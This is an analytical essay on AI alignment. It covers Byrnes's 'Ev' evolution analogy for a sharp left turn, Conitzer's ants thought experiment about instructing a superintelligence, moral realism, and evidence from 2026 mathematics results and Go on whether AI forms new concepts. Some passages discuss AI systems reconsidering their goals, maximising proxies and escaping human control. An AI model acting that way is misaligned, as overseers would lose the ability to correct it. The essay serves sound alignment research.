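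People still dislike pain and enjoy sugar, but they have also invented ice cream, video games and hormonal birth control, and some take drugs to suppress the hunger Ev gave them. In the original environment, Ev's drives led people to have about as many surviving descendants as they could. People never wanted this as such, which mattered much more once they had remade their environment.

Unlike evolution, Ev designs deliberately and tests her work. Byrnes uses the story to argue that care at the start does not let a designer predict what a learner will want once it has transformed its own situation. He also uses it to answer Pope's claim that the human leap was a one-off. He is confident that if Ev left for another 100,000 years, she would come back to an even bigger surprise, because people would have kept generating, selecting and accumulating ideas.

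It is less clear that Ev should be disappointed. Byrnes cites Jacob Cannell and Katja Grace, who argue that humans are doing rather well by evolution's standards, since they are numerous and most still want children. Commenters pointed out that people avoid injury as keenly as ever, even from new dangers such as cars, and that societies sometimes notice that a pleasure is harmful and cut back on it, as they did with nicotine. One commenter expected AI training to teach "don't kill humans" so strongly that the lesson would survive in a similar way.

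Byrnes replies to Cannell and Grace by asking how Ev would react if future doctors replaced human DNA with an artificial molecule that prevents cancer. She might be delighted if she wanted people to pass on hereditary information of any kind, or horrified if she cared about DNA itself. The question has no answer, because she would have designed the same humans in either case and nobody could tell from her design which she wanted.

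### From new data to new concepts

This argument applies to concepts that nobody has valued only if a system's new data leads to new concepts and some of those concepts fall outside existing values, and neither is guaranteed.

A program could generate a billion correct sums and train on them without learning anything beyond addition. Some researchers suspect that language models trained on their own checked answers are doing something similar, and just becoming more likely to give answers they could already give. To test this, they measure the chance that a model solves a problem at least once in k attempts, which for a single problem is:

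pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

A model with a 1% chance of solving a problem on each attempt will solve it at least once in 500 attempts about 99% of the time. Training might raise the chance per attempt to 50%, which is a large practical improvement, but the original model could already find the solution. If the original model's chance were zero, no number of attempts would be enough, so success after training would be better evidence of a new ability.

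*Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) cites an earlier study in which standard training often improved a model's success on the first attempt without expanding the range of problems it could solve in many attempts. Every attempt fails on the problems that most require new ways of reasoning, so those problems provide no training signal. A curriculum that leads from easier problems to harder ones can overcome this. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) also argues that training can produce new abilities, because training on simple sub-tasks lets a model build chains of reasoning that it did not produce before. *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (2026) attributes the gain in one model to a few decisions that the model would not have made before training. But a new chain of familiar steps need not contain a new concept, so even the optimistic results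 establish less than Byrnes's argument requires.

Finzi and colleagues offer better support with the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off according to a few simple rules. Certain patterns, such as gliders, move across the grid and interact in predictable ways, though the rules are only about cells. An observer with unlimited computing power could simulate every cell and would not need the idea of a glider, but one with less power predicts the grid better by learning what kinds of objects it contains and how they behave. Finzi and colleagues warn that such structure may not help with any given task. Still, a research system with limited computing power would have good reason to form concepts that were not in its data, especially when studying something complicated.

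Most such concepts would not affect human values. A new idea in algebra may affect nobody, and a new principle of virology may only help the system predict deaths, which people already want to prevent. A concept causes trouble when it divides something people care about, as with the disease, or separates things that had always gone together, as with DNA and having descendants.

Most of Ev's other surprises are of a different kind. A liking for sugar does apply to ice cream, but too strongly. Ice cream is a new option that triggers an old drive, so it illustrates the danger of giving a learner a crude stand-in for what the designer wanted. Byrnes does imagine cases in which it is unclear what Ev's original aim would favour, such as the replacement of DNA, people uploading their minds to computers, or AI systems colonising the galaxy after humans die out, but these all lie in the future. His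 argument therefore gives more reason to expect surprising behaviour than to expect a shortage of value data. However, it requires only that a few of the new concepts a system keeps forming cause trouble.

### Three optimistic replies

Byrnes considers the reply that people will stay involved at nearly every step. When a human and an AI system discover something together, the human can evaluate it before the system continues. People were using language models this way when he wrote. *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* similarly reports that people could still understand what models were doing by reading their work directly, though some of it was long enough that they wanted help. Byrnes accepts that a sharp left turn would not occur if an AI system always shared its supervisors' concepts and they continually corrected it. But he thinks people are involved at present because the systems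 can't select and accumulate ideas without them, and he expects developers to remove that limitation.

One commenter thought the change would at least be slow. The philosopher Toby Ord estimated that the computing power needed to train a model rises as the 20th power of the accuracy desired, so doubling the accuracy would take about a million times as much. Developers would then have time to find and fix problems in each generation of models. Byrnes answered that autonomous learning does not depend on scale. People today have much the same brains as their ancestors who made stone tools 100,000 years ago, so humans advanced beyond those tools without more computing power.

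Another commenter suggested that people could ask a system what would happen if they followed a plan, and then judge the plan themselves. Byrnes doubts that prediction and judgement can be separated so neatly. To explain a discovery, the system has to choose which effects to mention and which comparisons to draw, and those choices depend on what it treats as important. If it has ideas that people lack, its judgement will shape theirs. The suggestion is weakest in that case, because people would be relying on the system's values while trying to apply their own.

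Another reply is that good motives will persist even if the system works alone. A system that wants to help with protein design would use its inventiveness on proteins and have no reason to reinvent its own goals. Byrnes is unsure about this. Soares has argued that serious research requires a system to think about its own thinking, which could lead it to reconsider what it wants. Byrnes thinks this step could go well or badly, depending on how developers had built the system.

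Byrnes also worries that an obedient system would not be enough. Governments fund research on dangerous viruses whose risks, in his view, far outweigh the benefits, and a system that follows human preferences might help them do it. Commenters replied that anyone with such a system could ask it how to prevent catastrophes. Byrnes answered that many people already have money and clever staff, and almost none of them ask their staff this. This concern about obedience is reasonable, but it would arise even if AI never produced a new concept.

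The remaining reply is that developers can do better than Ev. They can test a system before releasing it, look inside it and watch it as it works, whereas she left hers alone for 100,000 years. They can also describe what they want in far more detail. One commenter noted that language models learn from sources including court rulings, thousands of philosophy books and millions of personal stories with other people's reactions to them. Another argued that Ev had to tie human drives to simple signals such as taste, while developers could aim a system at a concept it had already learned, such as human flourishing. The commenter expected such a concept to apply to a wider range of situations.

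Byrnes had proposed a plan of that kind himself, but he says only that such ideas are not certain to cause human extinction. He thinks obedience is not enough, so he would want the chosen goal to keep working without correction, however the system changed its world model. Ev's story is little help in judging whether it would, because she never tried to make a learned concept a permanent goal.

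## The view that humans could not judge some of what a superintelligence would discover

Pope and Byrnes disagree about whether an AI system's values would keep pace with its abilities. Conitzer sets that question aside by assuming an AI that wants to follow instructions and mostly doesn't take them too literally. In his chapter, he asks what people could sensibly tell it to do. The AI is a superintelligence, far more intelligent than humans in every field. It would probably have options that no human had thought of, and people's instructions would still have to cover them.

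Since no human can describe such an option, Conitzer puts humans in the superintelligence's place and has them carry out instructions from ants. The reader then knows what the more intelligent party knows and can see what the ants are missing.

The humans have to do what the ants would want by the ants' own concepts, even if humans think something else would be better for them. Conitzer also rules out changing the ants' brains ("no cyborgs and no biohacking"). He admits that ants could never have gained this control, and that people build AI whereas ants did not build people. He thinks neither point matters, because he is asking what success would look like, not how to achieve it.

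He tells the story in seven short memoirs, each by a human living under a different policy. In several, a disease spreads through the ant colonies.

### Policies that restrict the humans' actions

Under the simplest policy, humans help only with tasks that ants already recognise, such as building bridges and spearing anteaters. The humans have never studied disease, so when ants start dying in large numbers, the humans do not know how to respond, or even whether they should. They contentedly carry on with their usual tasks while the colonies collapse.

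Under another policy, the humans can study whatever they like in their spare time but can still act only as before. They soon identify a fungus as the cause but do nothing about it. With fewer colonies left, they have fewer bridges to build and more time for science. Conitzer thinks AI developers could end up with this arrangement by training a system on demonstrations of the actions they want, or by forbidding it to act on theories they can't understand.

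The ants could instead have the humans only answer questions, as in Yoshua Bengio's proposal for a "Scientist AI". The humans learn to tell the ants where food and predators are, though an ant that knows where a predator is can't always escape it. But the humans can't explain infection to the ants. *Rational Alignments of Superintelligences via Debates* (Sornwanee, 2026) studies a similar arrangement, in which AI systems know the correct answer to a question and the human does not, and tries to get good answers by controlling how the two sides interact. That could help with an AI that would otherwise mislead people, but the ants have a different problem, because they can't understand the answer even when the humans are honest.

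The humans do somewhat better when they are allowed to act on their own theories, provided the ants can recognise each action. They lead infected ants away from the colony and keep others from following. But they can't develop an antifungal drug, because the ants could not recognise that as an action, and the fungus eventually spreads anyway. Conitzer adds that humans could abuse even recognisable actions, for instance by steering ants towards an anteater to rescue them at the last moment.

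The fungus is an easier case than it looks, since the ants already want their colonies to survive. These four policies fail because they limit the humans' methods. The ants might do better to specify the results they want.

### Policies that specify results

Specifying results can also go wrong. In one memoir, the humans get deep satisfaction from killing anteaters near ant colonies, so they breed anteaters on vast farms, release them beside the colonies and spear them. Some anteaters eat many ants first, which saddens the humans, but the arrangement gives the humans the most satisfaction on average.

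AI researchers have long worried about systems that maximise a measure instead of the thing it stands for. In the usual stories, such as the AI that turns everything into paperclips, people could have seen the disaster coming. But the ants could not have foreseen the farms, and nobody could explain the farms to them afterwards. Asking the ants for feedback might even make things worse, since an ant at the colony would see only humans working hard to kill anteaters.

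The ants might avoid this by declaring some things sacred and letting the humans do anything else. In this memoir, nobody may alter an ant hill or move the ants off the Earth. The humans guard against new diseases, start to intervene against meteorites and volcanoes, and plan to move the Earth to safety as the sun changes. To protect this one species, which doesn't know what a planet is, they have filled Mars and many other planets with laboratories.

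This policy deals with the fungus, but it fixes the ants' way of life permanently. They might have liked to live on other planets in slightly different hills, and the humans can never offer them the chance. Conitzer also doubts that anyone could cleanly separate the sacred from the rest. Some concepts may not correspond to anything real, and then the humans would not know what to protect. He gives the example of people who care what happens to ghosts. An AI that knows there are no ghosts would be in a difficult position.

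Conitzer allows that some people might settle for a future like this, as long as they acknowledge what they are giving up. But because they can't understand the options they would lose, they couldn't tell whether they were giving up a minor convenience or most of what makes a life worth living.

### What an ant would want if it could understand

The last policy is meant to recover those options. A Council for the Determination of Counterfactual Ant Preferences works out what the ants would want if they could comprehend what humans comprehend. It interprets their behaviour and the little they can communicate, having long ago given up on asking them about such things. Its members have many rival theories of how to do this. The memoir's narrator, an engineer, helps accelerate ants to nearly the speed of light, so that time passes more slowly for them and they can watch other colonies develop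 quickly. The Council decided, after some controversy, that the ants would probably want this.

Some alignment proposals work in a similar way. Stuart Russell, for example, wants AI systems to treat human preferences as uncertain and to learn about them from human behaviour. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating beliefs on evidence, shows how little behaviour might tell the Council:

P(H₁ | D) / P(H₂ | D) = [P(D | H₁) / P(D | H₂)] × [P(H₁) / P(H₂)]

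Here H₁ is the theory that the ants would want the flight, H₂ is the theory that they would not, and D is everything the Council has observed. If both theories predict the same behaviour on the ground, the first bracket equals 1 and the evidence doesn't change the Council's confidence in either theory. A Council that started out 60% sure of H₁ would still be 60% sure however long it watched the ants.

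The Council could reply that ants that eagerly explore new ground would probably enjoy the flight, but only by assuming that crossing an unfamiliar field is like travelling near the speed of light in the respects that matter to ants. The disease researcher had the same difficulty deciding whether judgements about past patients applied equally to both types.

More evidence would help only if there were a fact to find, and Conitzer is not sure there is one. He says the ants would have to be different from what they are to understand such an option.

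People often sensibly ask what someone would want if they knew more. A woman about to drink from a glass of bleach would not want it if she knew what it was, because she already wants to stay alive. The information changes her choice of means but not that desire. To judge the flight, an ant needs new mental capacities as well as information, and there are many ways to supply them. Suppose one enhanced ant acquires something like human curiosity, while another understands just as much physics but keeps an overriding attachment to its nest. The first might love the flight and the second might hate it, and nothing about the original ant shows which reaction reflects what it would want. The Council can't ask the original ant to choose between the enhancements, because the ant doesn't understand those either, and it can't ask an enhanced ant without having already chosen an enhancement.

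The question may still have an answer in some cases. Any enhanced ant that cared about its colony would presumably reject the anteater farms, so the Council could rule them out without deciding which enhancement was right. It could be less confident in judging the flight. In general, the more an ant would have to change to understand an option, the more its possible successors could disagree about it.

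Courts have had to answer a version of this question about people. In *Superintendent of Belchertown State School v. Saikewicz* (1977), Massachusetts's highest court considered whether Joseph Saikewicz, who had leukaemia, should have chemotherapy. He had a profound intellectual disability and had never been able to communicate his views. The court asked what he would decide if he were competent but had to take his present and future incompetence into account.

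That last condition changed the result. Most people choose chemotherapy, but they know why they are in pain and can hope that the treatment will help. The court thought it fairer to compare Saikewicz with people who knew only that something outside their experience would hurt them, in strange surroundings, for benefits they could not understand. It upheld the decision to withhold treatment, which had a low chance of bringing remission and was certain to cause suffering. The judges insisted that they were looking for Saikewicz's own wants and needs, but accepted that they might have to rely more on objective criteria than they would for someone whose family had known their views.

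New York's highest court reached the opposite result in 1981, in the case of John Storar, a 52-year-old man with terminal cancer and a similar disability. His mother refused blood transfusions on his behalf, partly because she believed they would be against his wishes if he were competent, as *Eichner v. Dillon* records. The court treated him like an infant and did not let her withhold them, according to Casebriefs' *In re Storar*. In the companion case, the court let a guardian refuse treatment for a man who had stated his wishes before he lost consciousness. The medical facts differed from those in the Massachusetts case, since transfusions could prevent Storar from dying of blood loss. But New York gave weight to wishes that a patient had expressed and declined to construct them for a patient who had never been able to express any. Massachusetts still constructs such wishes under Massachusetts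 Legislature's *Section 5-306A*, which requires courts that authorise certain treatments to provide for a review at least once a year of whether the patient, "if competent", would no longer consent.

The Massachusetts court had a much easier task than the Council. The judges shared Saikewicz's capacity for pain and fear, and they knew what competent people are like. Much of their reasoning concerned how the treatment would feel to him as he was. The Council could similarly ask whether the flight would frighten the ants. That would protect the ants from some bad options, but the Council still wouldn't know whether the flight had value that only an ant with greater understanding could appreciate.

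The analogy leaves out one human advantage, which is that people, unlike ants, can discuss options beyond their understanding in general terms and leave instructions about them. They could tell an AI never to use such options, to use only those it can undo, or to follow some procedure for working out what people would want. They would still be choosing among policies much like the seven in the memoirs, but they could at least choose deliberately and decide which drawbacks to accept.

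### Whether AI would get so far ahead

Conitzer's chapter appears in Nyholm, Kasirzadeh and Zerilli's *Contemporary Debates in the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The book's series normally pairs opposing essays, but his is the only one under the question "Can We Solve the Value Alignment Problem?", so the most direct replies in the book are the ones he raises himself. He wonders why talented researchers work on approaches that fail in his story, and suggests that many of them have a less extreme kind of AI in mind.

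Perhaps AI will become smarter than people but still be comprehensible to them. It might understand every subject about as well as a gifted person could understand one after a lifetime of study. With enough effort and help, people could then still contribute usefully to its decisions. Its discoveries would reach the third grade of novelty (concepts that people can learn only through long exposure) but not the fourth.

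One argument that humans could judge whatever a superintelligence discovered is that human intelligence may already be close to a ceiling, at least for minds of similar design. Conitzer finds that implausible because humans appeared so recently. He has more sympathy for the idea that language, culture and help from AI will let people go on learning indefinitely. But that would be enough only if human brains could eventually grasp everything important, and he doesn't see how anyone could be confident of that. He points to quantum physics, which people still struggle to understand intuitively a century after its development.

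Quantum physics is weak evidence for his point. It shows that a theory can defy human intuition, but humans discovered it, and physicists calculate with it reliably. People who find it baffling can still judge whether they want the lasers and medical scanners that depend on it.

Partial understanding may be worth having too. *Automation Without Understanding* (2026) argues that mathematicians would not make humanity equal to a superintelligence, but that a society without them would be less able to inspect minds it can't otherwise comprehend. Experiments have begun to test how much experts can learn from machines.

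Other replies concern different kinds of AI. A system might be far better than people at a few things, such as designing an organism that kills everyone, while understanding much of the world less well than they do. Or it might imitate people so well that it becomes dangerous without understanding much at all. Conitzer considers both worries sensible, and in both cases people could recognise the harm. A third kind of AI might be just capable enough to build a superintelligence. People could ask it to help write the instructions, but he warns that it would probably know as little as they do about how things look to a superintelligence.

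He also imagines an AI that surpasses people intellectually but has no idea what it is like to be human, much as a scientist who had lived in a black-and-white room could know all about colour without knowing what it is like to see red. This would make human judgements more valuable, because people would know something the AI could not work out for itself. However, that knowledge would not help them judge an option they couldn't understand.

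Nyholm and colleagues summarise two neighbouring chapters that bear on how much Conitzer has shown. Atoosa Kasirzadeh distinguishes aiming for perfect alignment from aiming for adequate alignment. Conitzer concludes that no policy seems completely satisfactory, which leaves open whether one of them, such as protecting sacred concepts, would be adequate. Roman Yampolskiy argues that nobody could control a superintelligent, self-improving AI without sacrificing either safety or capability. The ants face a similar trade-off when they forbid the antifungal drug, although Yampolskiy is writing about keeping control and Conitzer assumes that the humans obey.

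### Moral realism

The Council might eventually stop guessing at the ants' preferences and instead maximise their pleasure minus their pain. Conitzer objects that it would then be acting mainly on its own conclusions about what is good for ants, which is not how people usually think about aligning AI. But if those conclusions were correct, the ants might have little reason to complain.

This depends partly on moral realism, the view that there are facts about right and wrong that don't depend on what anyone thinks. Conitzer suggests that if realism is true, people might feel more comfortable with a superintelligence in control, because it would be more likely than they are to discover those facts. It could then evaluate an option that no human understood, without any data on how humans value it.

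Even if there are moral facts, the AI would still have to find them. Yudkowsky's argument about feedback also applies here, because a system that gets them wrong may never see a prediction fail. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) notes that philosophers dispute whether sufficiently intelligent creatures would converge on the same moral insights, and adds that an AI that recognised those insights might not act on them. Conitzer hopes that it would be naturally inclined to, or that alignment work would push it far enough in the right direction for it to fill in the rest. If alignment work is needed, people would still have to do some of the work that realism seemed to make unnecessary.

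People might also dislike what a superintelligence discovers about morality. Conitzer imagines that the right thing to do is to let humanity gradually die out and fill the universe with a society of lizards. In *Evolutionary debunking and value alignment*, Dale and Saad use "the normative problem" to mean the question of which values AI systems should have. Someone who wants AI to serve human interests would answer it differently from someone who wants AI to do whatever is right, and moral realism does not change the first person's mind.

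The Council also could not learn from realism what the ants would want, but it could ask what is right instead. That question may be easier for a superintelligence, but relying on it takes the decision away from the ants. If realism is false, the Council does not have this option, and Conitzer expects unintended consequences to be harder to avoid.

### A "philosophy-complete" problem

Since the answer seems to depend on whether moral realism is true and whether an outsider can know what an experience is like, Conitzer suggests that aligning a superintelligence may be "philosophy-complete". He borrows the term from computer science, where a problem is complete for a class if it belongs to the class and solving it would solve every other problem in the class. By analogy, aligning a superintelligence really well would require resolving every sensible question in philosophy.

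Conitzer calls this a bold claim but gives only part of the argument for it. To call a problem complete, a computer scientist has to show that every problem in the class reduces to it. Conitzer connects alignment with two large philosophical questions and says it is not hard to connect others, but it is unclear why an AI's instructors would need to settle, for example, whether numbers exist. His examples better support the narrower claim that instructors would need answers to several questions philosophers have never agreed on.

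Conitzer doesn't think this makes the task hopeless. Computer scientists rarely look for fast, exact solutions to NP-complete problems, but they often find methods that work reasonably well in practice. He hopes people might likewise find reasonably good ways to align a superintelligence, with help from advanced AI that is not yet superhuman or through a long period of reflection, if they can avoid a race to build it.

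The comparison is too encouraging in one respect, because anyone can, by definition, quickly check a proposed solution to an NP-complete problem. A delivery company that can't find the shortest route for its vans can still measure two routes and use the shorter one. People comparing two policies for a superintelligence could measure deaths, pain and other effects they recognised, but they would have no such measure for the options they couldn't understand.

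## Evidence on whether AI systems have created new concepts by themselves

Conitzer's superintelligence is hypothetical, but real AI systems have made discoveries that help test whether abilities can grow without new outside data, as Byrnes expects and Pope doubts. In January 2025, Byrnes wrote that no AI had autonomously proved a long-standing conjecture. That is no longer true, because AI systems settled hundreds of open problems in mathematics during 2026. But a system can answer an old question without forming a new concept, and people can usually value the answer in terms they already use.

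### Results, methods and concepts

A result is a newly established fact, such as a theorem or a measurement. A method is a way of getting results. A concept is reusable, so the best sign that someone has created one is that it proves useful on a problem other than the one it came from.

The history of quasicrystals shows the difference between a new result and a new concept. In 1982, Dan Shechtman observed a diffraction pattern with fivefold symmetry, which the accepted theory of crystals ruled out (Bisht, Kumar and colleagues, *Agentic AI Scientists Are Not Built For Autonomous Scientific Discovery*, 2026). He got this new result with an old method, diffraction, but scientists could make sense of it only once they had the concept of a quasi-periodic crystal, whose atoms follow an orderly arrangement that never exactly repeats. Shechtman won a Nobel Prize 29 years after the observation.

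In mathematics, the main achievement can be choosing the definitions. In *The fall of the theorem economy*, the mathematician David Bessis (2026) describes one of his best theorems as "shockingly easy to prove" once the preliminaries are right. Counting only theorems would therefore miss most of what he had done.

If an AI system applies its own idea to a new problem, that should count as reuse, even if no person ever uses the idea. DeMillo and Lipton (2026) argue in *The Industrialization of Noise* that a theorem enters shared knowledge only after people have read it, criticised it, generalised it and absorbed it into their work. By that test, an AI proof that nobody reads adds no concepts. The test may suit human mathematics, but it is too strict here because people don't reuse machine-only concepts. Outsiders can see the proofs that a system publishes but not most of the ideas it used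 to find them, so the published record can reveal a new concept but can't show that a system formed none.

### What people supplied

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released 722 papers on 372 open problems in mathematics. By the company's count, the papers fully solve 63% of the problems and settle special cases of another 27% (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, *On mass-produced math*, 2026). Lean has checked complete proofs for 42% of the results. OpenAI soon withdrew three of its proofs and repaired 14 others, which is normal in research mathematics.

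OpenAI says that almost every one of these results came from a single AI agent working from a single prompt, as Slashdot reported in *OpenAI Unleashes Hundreds More Math Results Upon a Field Already In Shock* (2026). The average result took about three hours of ordinary computing. But OpenAI published the prompts for only ten results, so outsiders can't tell how much help the other prompts gave. For ten earlier results that OpenAI released, people prepared the manuscripts with the same model that had found the arguments, according to a company statement that Mowshowitz quotes in *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*.

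People also supplied the questions. OpenAI gave its model about 4,000 open problems, and it made progress on roughly one in eleven. Writing such questions takes judgement. According to Quanta Magazine (2026), the mathematician Paul Erdős left behind hundreds of problems, some of them ambiguous, and Thomas Bloom, who collects them on a website, had to work out the most sensible version of each. An AI system that solves one of these problems starts from a question that two mathematicians have already made precise.

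The number of open problems solved with AI is limited evidence of whether AI systems have created new concepts. In *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, djbinder (2026) ranked open problems by how often papers mention them and found that 32 of the top 100 had been solved in the previous six months. That is more than in the whole period from 1992 to 2025, when the record for a single year was four. Some of the solutions came from AI systems and others from people who relied heavily on AI. But the ranking includes only problems that mathematicians could already state, so a system could solve all 100 without forming a new concept. The count would also miss any new concepts that didn't help solve these problems. *How much has discovery accelerated?* (2026) reports that submissions of mathematics papers doubled in some areas in less than a year, but that the value of AI's contributions is hard to measure.

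Most of the AI results are general arguments, not counterexamples. Counterexamples account for 78 of OpenAI's 372 results, or 21%. Among the 300 most-mentioned problems, djbinder found that counterexamples made up a fifth of AI results, compared with a quarter of human results over the past decade. A system might disprove a claim about all numbers by searching for one number that breaks it, without any new idea. A general argument has to cover every case at once, so a system needs a method to find one, though that method may be old.

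It can be hard to tell whether a method came from the AI or from the people working with it. Epoch AI, a research organisation that keeps a benchmark of open problems, counts a problem as solved by AI only if the core ideas clearly came from the AI. It declined to count one solution because the human authors said they could not clearly separate their own reasoning from the AI's. De Toffoli and Duede note in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph* that OpenAI's September proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the motion of fluids, set off a heated dispute over the same question.

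### New methods from old parts

The best-known result in OpenAI's October release concerns the Riemann zeta function. The function's zeros, the points where it equals zero, determine how regularly the prime numbers are spaced. The zeros that matter all have a real part between 0 and 1. The Riemann hypothesis, from 1859, states that their real part is always 1/2.

Before October, mathematicians had ruled out zeros only in a sliver of the strip that gets narrower further up. OpenAI's model proved that no zero has a real part above 7/8. The zeros are symmetrical about the centre line, so none has a real part below 1/8 either, and the proof clears a quarter of the strip. As a result, the number of primes below x, written π(x), stays close to its predicted value, Li(x):

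|π(x) − Li(x)| ≤ x^(7/8), roughly

For x = 10⁸⁰, the error is at most about 10⁷⁰. The full Riemann hypothesis replaces the exponent 7/8 with 1/2, which lowers the limit to about 10⁴⁰.

This was a great result, but it is less clear that it contains a new concept. Leech and colleagues report that the paper introduces a new sieve, which is a technique for counting certain numbers by filtering out the rest. The paper itself describes its contribution as making two existing methods of comparison compatible. At least one later paper builds on the result, and four others in the same release cite it. But a mathematician can cite a theorem without using the ideas in its proof. The sieve would be a stronger candidate for a new concept if mathematicians or AI systems used it on unrelated problems.

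Another of OpenAI's papers concerns a version of Hilbert's tenth problem that asks whether any algorithm can decide, for every polynomial equation, whether the equation has a solution in fractions. Mathematicians have known since 1970 that no algorithm can do this for solutions in whole numbers. They could not extend the answer to fractions because nobody could find a suitable formula to pick out the whole numbers among the fractions. The model's 62-page proof does not need such a formula. Here too, the method is new, but mathematicians already knew about the problem and the obstacle.

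The release also shows AI reusing a human concept in unexpected places. The mathematician Roman Sauer is known for a trick that replaces a manifold, a kind of curved space, with an object from the study of dynamical systems. In Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), Sauer reports finding the trick in OpenAI's solutions to two problems that "could not be farther apart". He calls the solutions deeply creative. Sauer and other mathematicians had already developed the trick, so the creativity lay in seeing that it applied.

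In *The Mathocalypse*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026) expects that if mathematicians came to understand the clever new ideas in all 372 papers, they would use them to do all sorts of new things. If he is right, the release contains more concepts than anyone has yet found in it. Qi Guo (2026), in *Evaluating mathematical merit*, is more doubtful about AI's role and lists creating concepts among the contributions humans should still get credit for. But Guo is proposing a way to judge papers, and the list doesn't show that AI systems can't create concepts.

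### The proof of the Riemann hypothesis

Many mathematicians would have picked the Riemann hypothesis as the problem most likely to force an AI system to invent a new concept. Terence Tao, a Fields Medalist, said in March 2026 that a problem like it would probably need a new type of mathematics or a connection between previously unconnected areas. In October he said that AI still could not make progress on it.

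By August, Claude had made progress on a related question by raising the share of zeros known to lie on the centre line to at least 67.2%. Scientific American reported that Claude tried 650 ideas that failed and had 60 subordinate copies of itself check its approaches. The mathematician James Maynard saw no way to get from any of these approaches to a proof of the hypothesis itself. On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof that he and Claude had found by a different approach.

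Alpöge supplied the problem, much of the direction and a lot of preparation. He had planned to work on the hypothesis since he was a student. He began with two ideas that worked together in a simpler setting and led Claude to the corresponding situation in the real problem. Claude then supplied technical ideas that Alpöge had not foreseen, some in areas outside his expertise. It is doubtful whether this meets Epoch AI's standard for a problem solved by AI alone.

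Claude's most surprising suggestion came while the two were adapting an argument by the mathematician Sergei Stepanov. Stepanov's argument helps prove a version of the hypothesis for function fields, where polynomials play the part of whole numbers. To show that an equation has few solutions, Stepanov constructs a helper function that vanishes m times over at every solution. If this function can have at most D zeros, counting repeats, then the number of solutions, N, has a limit:

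N ≤ D/m

A larger m gives a tighter limit. Mathematicians usually check for repeated zeros by differentiating the function, but nobody knew how to do anything similar with whole numbers. The ideas from the simpler setting led Alpöge and Claude to try a chain of theta lifts instead. A theta lift is an established operation that turns one highly symmetrical function into another, and each lift in the chain acts as one more repeated zero. Claude suggested how long the chain should be, proposing about √x lifts for a sum over primes up to x, or about a thousand when x is a million.

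The rest of the proof draws on familiar tools. According to *The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026), it consists of one hard estimate, which uses the theta lifts, and two well-understood steps that derive the hypothesis from this estimate. Tony Zador, in *An Atlas of the Riemann Proof*, says that the proof needed no new kind of mathematics, as far as mathematicians can yet tell.

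Zador compared the Riemann proof with four other proofs written in Lean, three found by humans and one by AI. Its steps were spread over 12 of 35 fields of mathematics, more than for any of the others. When one step relied on another, the two belonged to different fields in 29% of cases, also the highest share. Zador is not a mathematician and sorted the steps automatically by the names of files and results, so the exact numbers mean little. But the results fit the second half of Tao's forecast, that the proof might come from a new connection between existing areas.

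Zador compares Claude's approach to that of Deep Blue, the program that beat Garry Kasparov at chess in 1997 by searching further ahead than any human could. A fast enough search might succeed without new concepts, but there are far too many possible arguments for any computer to try them all, so something had to steer Claude towards the promising ones. It may have used only concepts from the mathematical literature, or it may have formed others that don't appear in the finished proof.

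The chain of theta lifts is the best candidate for a new concept in the proof itself, though Alpöge and Claude came to it together. It is a general idea for imitating repeated zeros where none are available, and Alpöge expects the method to extend to a wider family of functions. Mathematicians have had only about two weeks to look for other uses. In *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*, the mathematician Kit Yates (2026) thinks the proof may be mathematics' equivalent of AlphaGo's 37th move. That comparison would require other mathematicians to take up the idea, as other players would in Go.

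Reuse is harder to judge because the proof first appeared as about 17 million lines of Lean in 175,187 files. Michael Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, ran four kinds of computer check on these files and found no errors. He has also been writing a guide to the proof in ordinary mathematical language. His 265-page draft of 22 November reduced the hard estimate to 13 statements that it did not yet prove, and included a census of the published results that the Lean proof uses.

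A census of new definitions would say more about new concepts. A definition that takes d lines to set up, and saves s lines each time the proof uses it, makes the proof shorter after n uses if:

n × s > d

A definition that takes 500 lines and saves 50 lines per use shortens a proof once it is used more than ten times. A definition that no mathematician had used before and that saved thousands of lines in many different places in the proof would be good evidence that Claude had formed a useful concept. On 25 November, a version of 76,000 lines appeared, about 1/220 the length of the original. Some of that reduction may come from better definitions, but some may come from removing repetition, so the length alone doesn't show whether Claude formed such a concept.

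OpenAI's proof about quantum Yang–Mills theory, released on 26 October, is less likely to contain a new concept of this kind, because physicists have used the theory for decades. The theory describes the particles that carry the strong nuclear force. The proof shows that a simplified version, without matter, is mathematically well defined in four dimensions. *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory* (Douglas, Gross and colleagues, 2026) reports that a committee of five outside experts accepted the proof in November but said that OpenAI had not properly credited the earlier human work behind it.

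### Ideas that players adopted from machines

Games provide clearer cases, because players had years to adopt what the machines found. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) collects 26 accounts of AI systems that surprised the people who built or studied them. Dharna, Lu and colleagues chose the accounts for being surprising, so the collection shows that this can happen, but not how often.

AlphaGo's 37th move in its second game against Lee Sedol was a shoulder hit, in which a player places a stone diagonally next to an opponent's stone. Go players learned as children to do this only on the third or fourth line from the edge of the board, but AlphaGo did it on the fifth. Some observers thought that the person placing the stones for the program had made a mistake. AlphaGo won the game, and according to David Silver, who led the project, players now consider the move reasonable. The move was a single result,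 but players have since adopted the broader concept that a shoulder hit can work higher up the board.

AlphaGo trained on human games before it played against itself, but its successor, AlphaGo Zero, started with only the rules. Over 40 days of training, it rediscovered joseki, the standard corner sequences that human players have refined over thousands of years, then replaced some of them with its own. Silver says that professionals have studied these new sequences and that they have become the norm in top competitions.

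The system's new joseki are the strongest evidence that an AI system has created concepts by itself. A joseki applies to many games and lets a player predict what comes next, so it meets the definition of a concept. The system formed the new joseki without human examples, reused them in its own play, and kept them because they helped it win. Human players then reused them too. AlphaZero's chess concepts, which grandmasters learned from example positions, are a similar case.

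The poker program Libratus is weaker evidence that AI systems have created new concepts, because poker players already had the idea of an overbet, which is a bet larger than the pot. Libratus beat champion players in 2017 partly by using overbets in a way that top players did not at the time. Its play showed that overbets were more effective than players had thought, which is closer to a new method than to a new concept.

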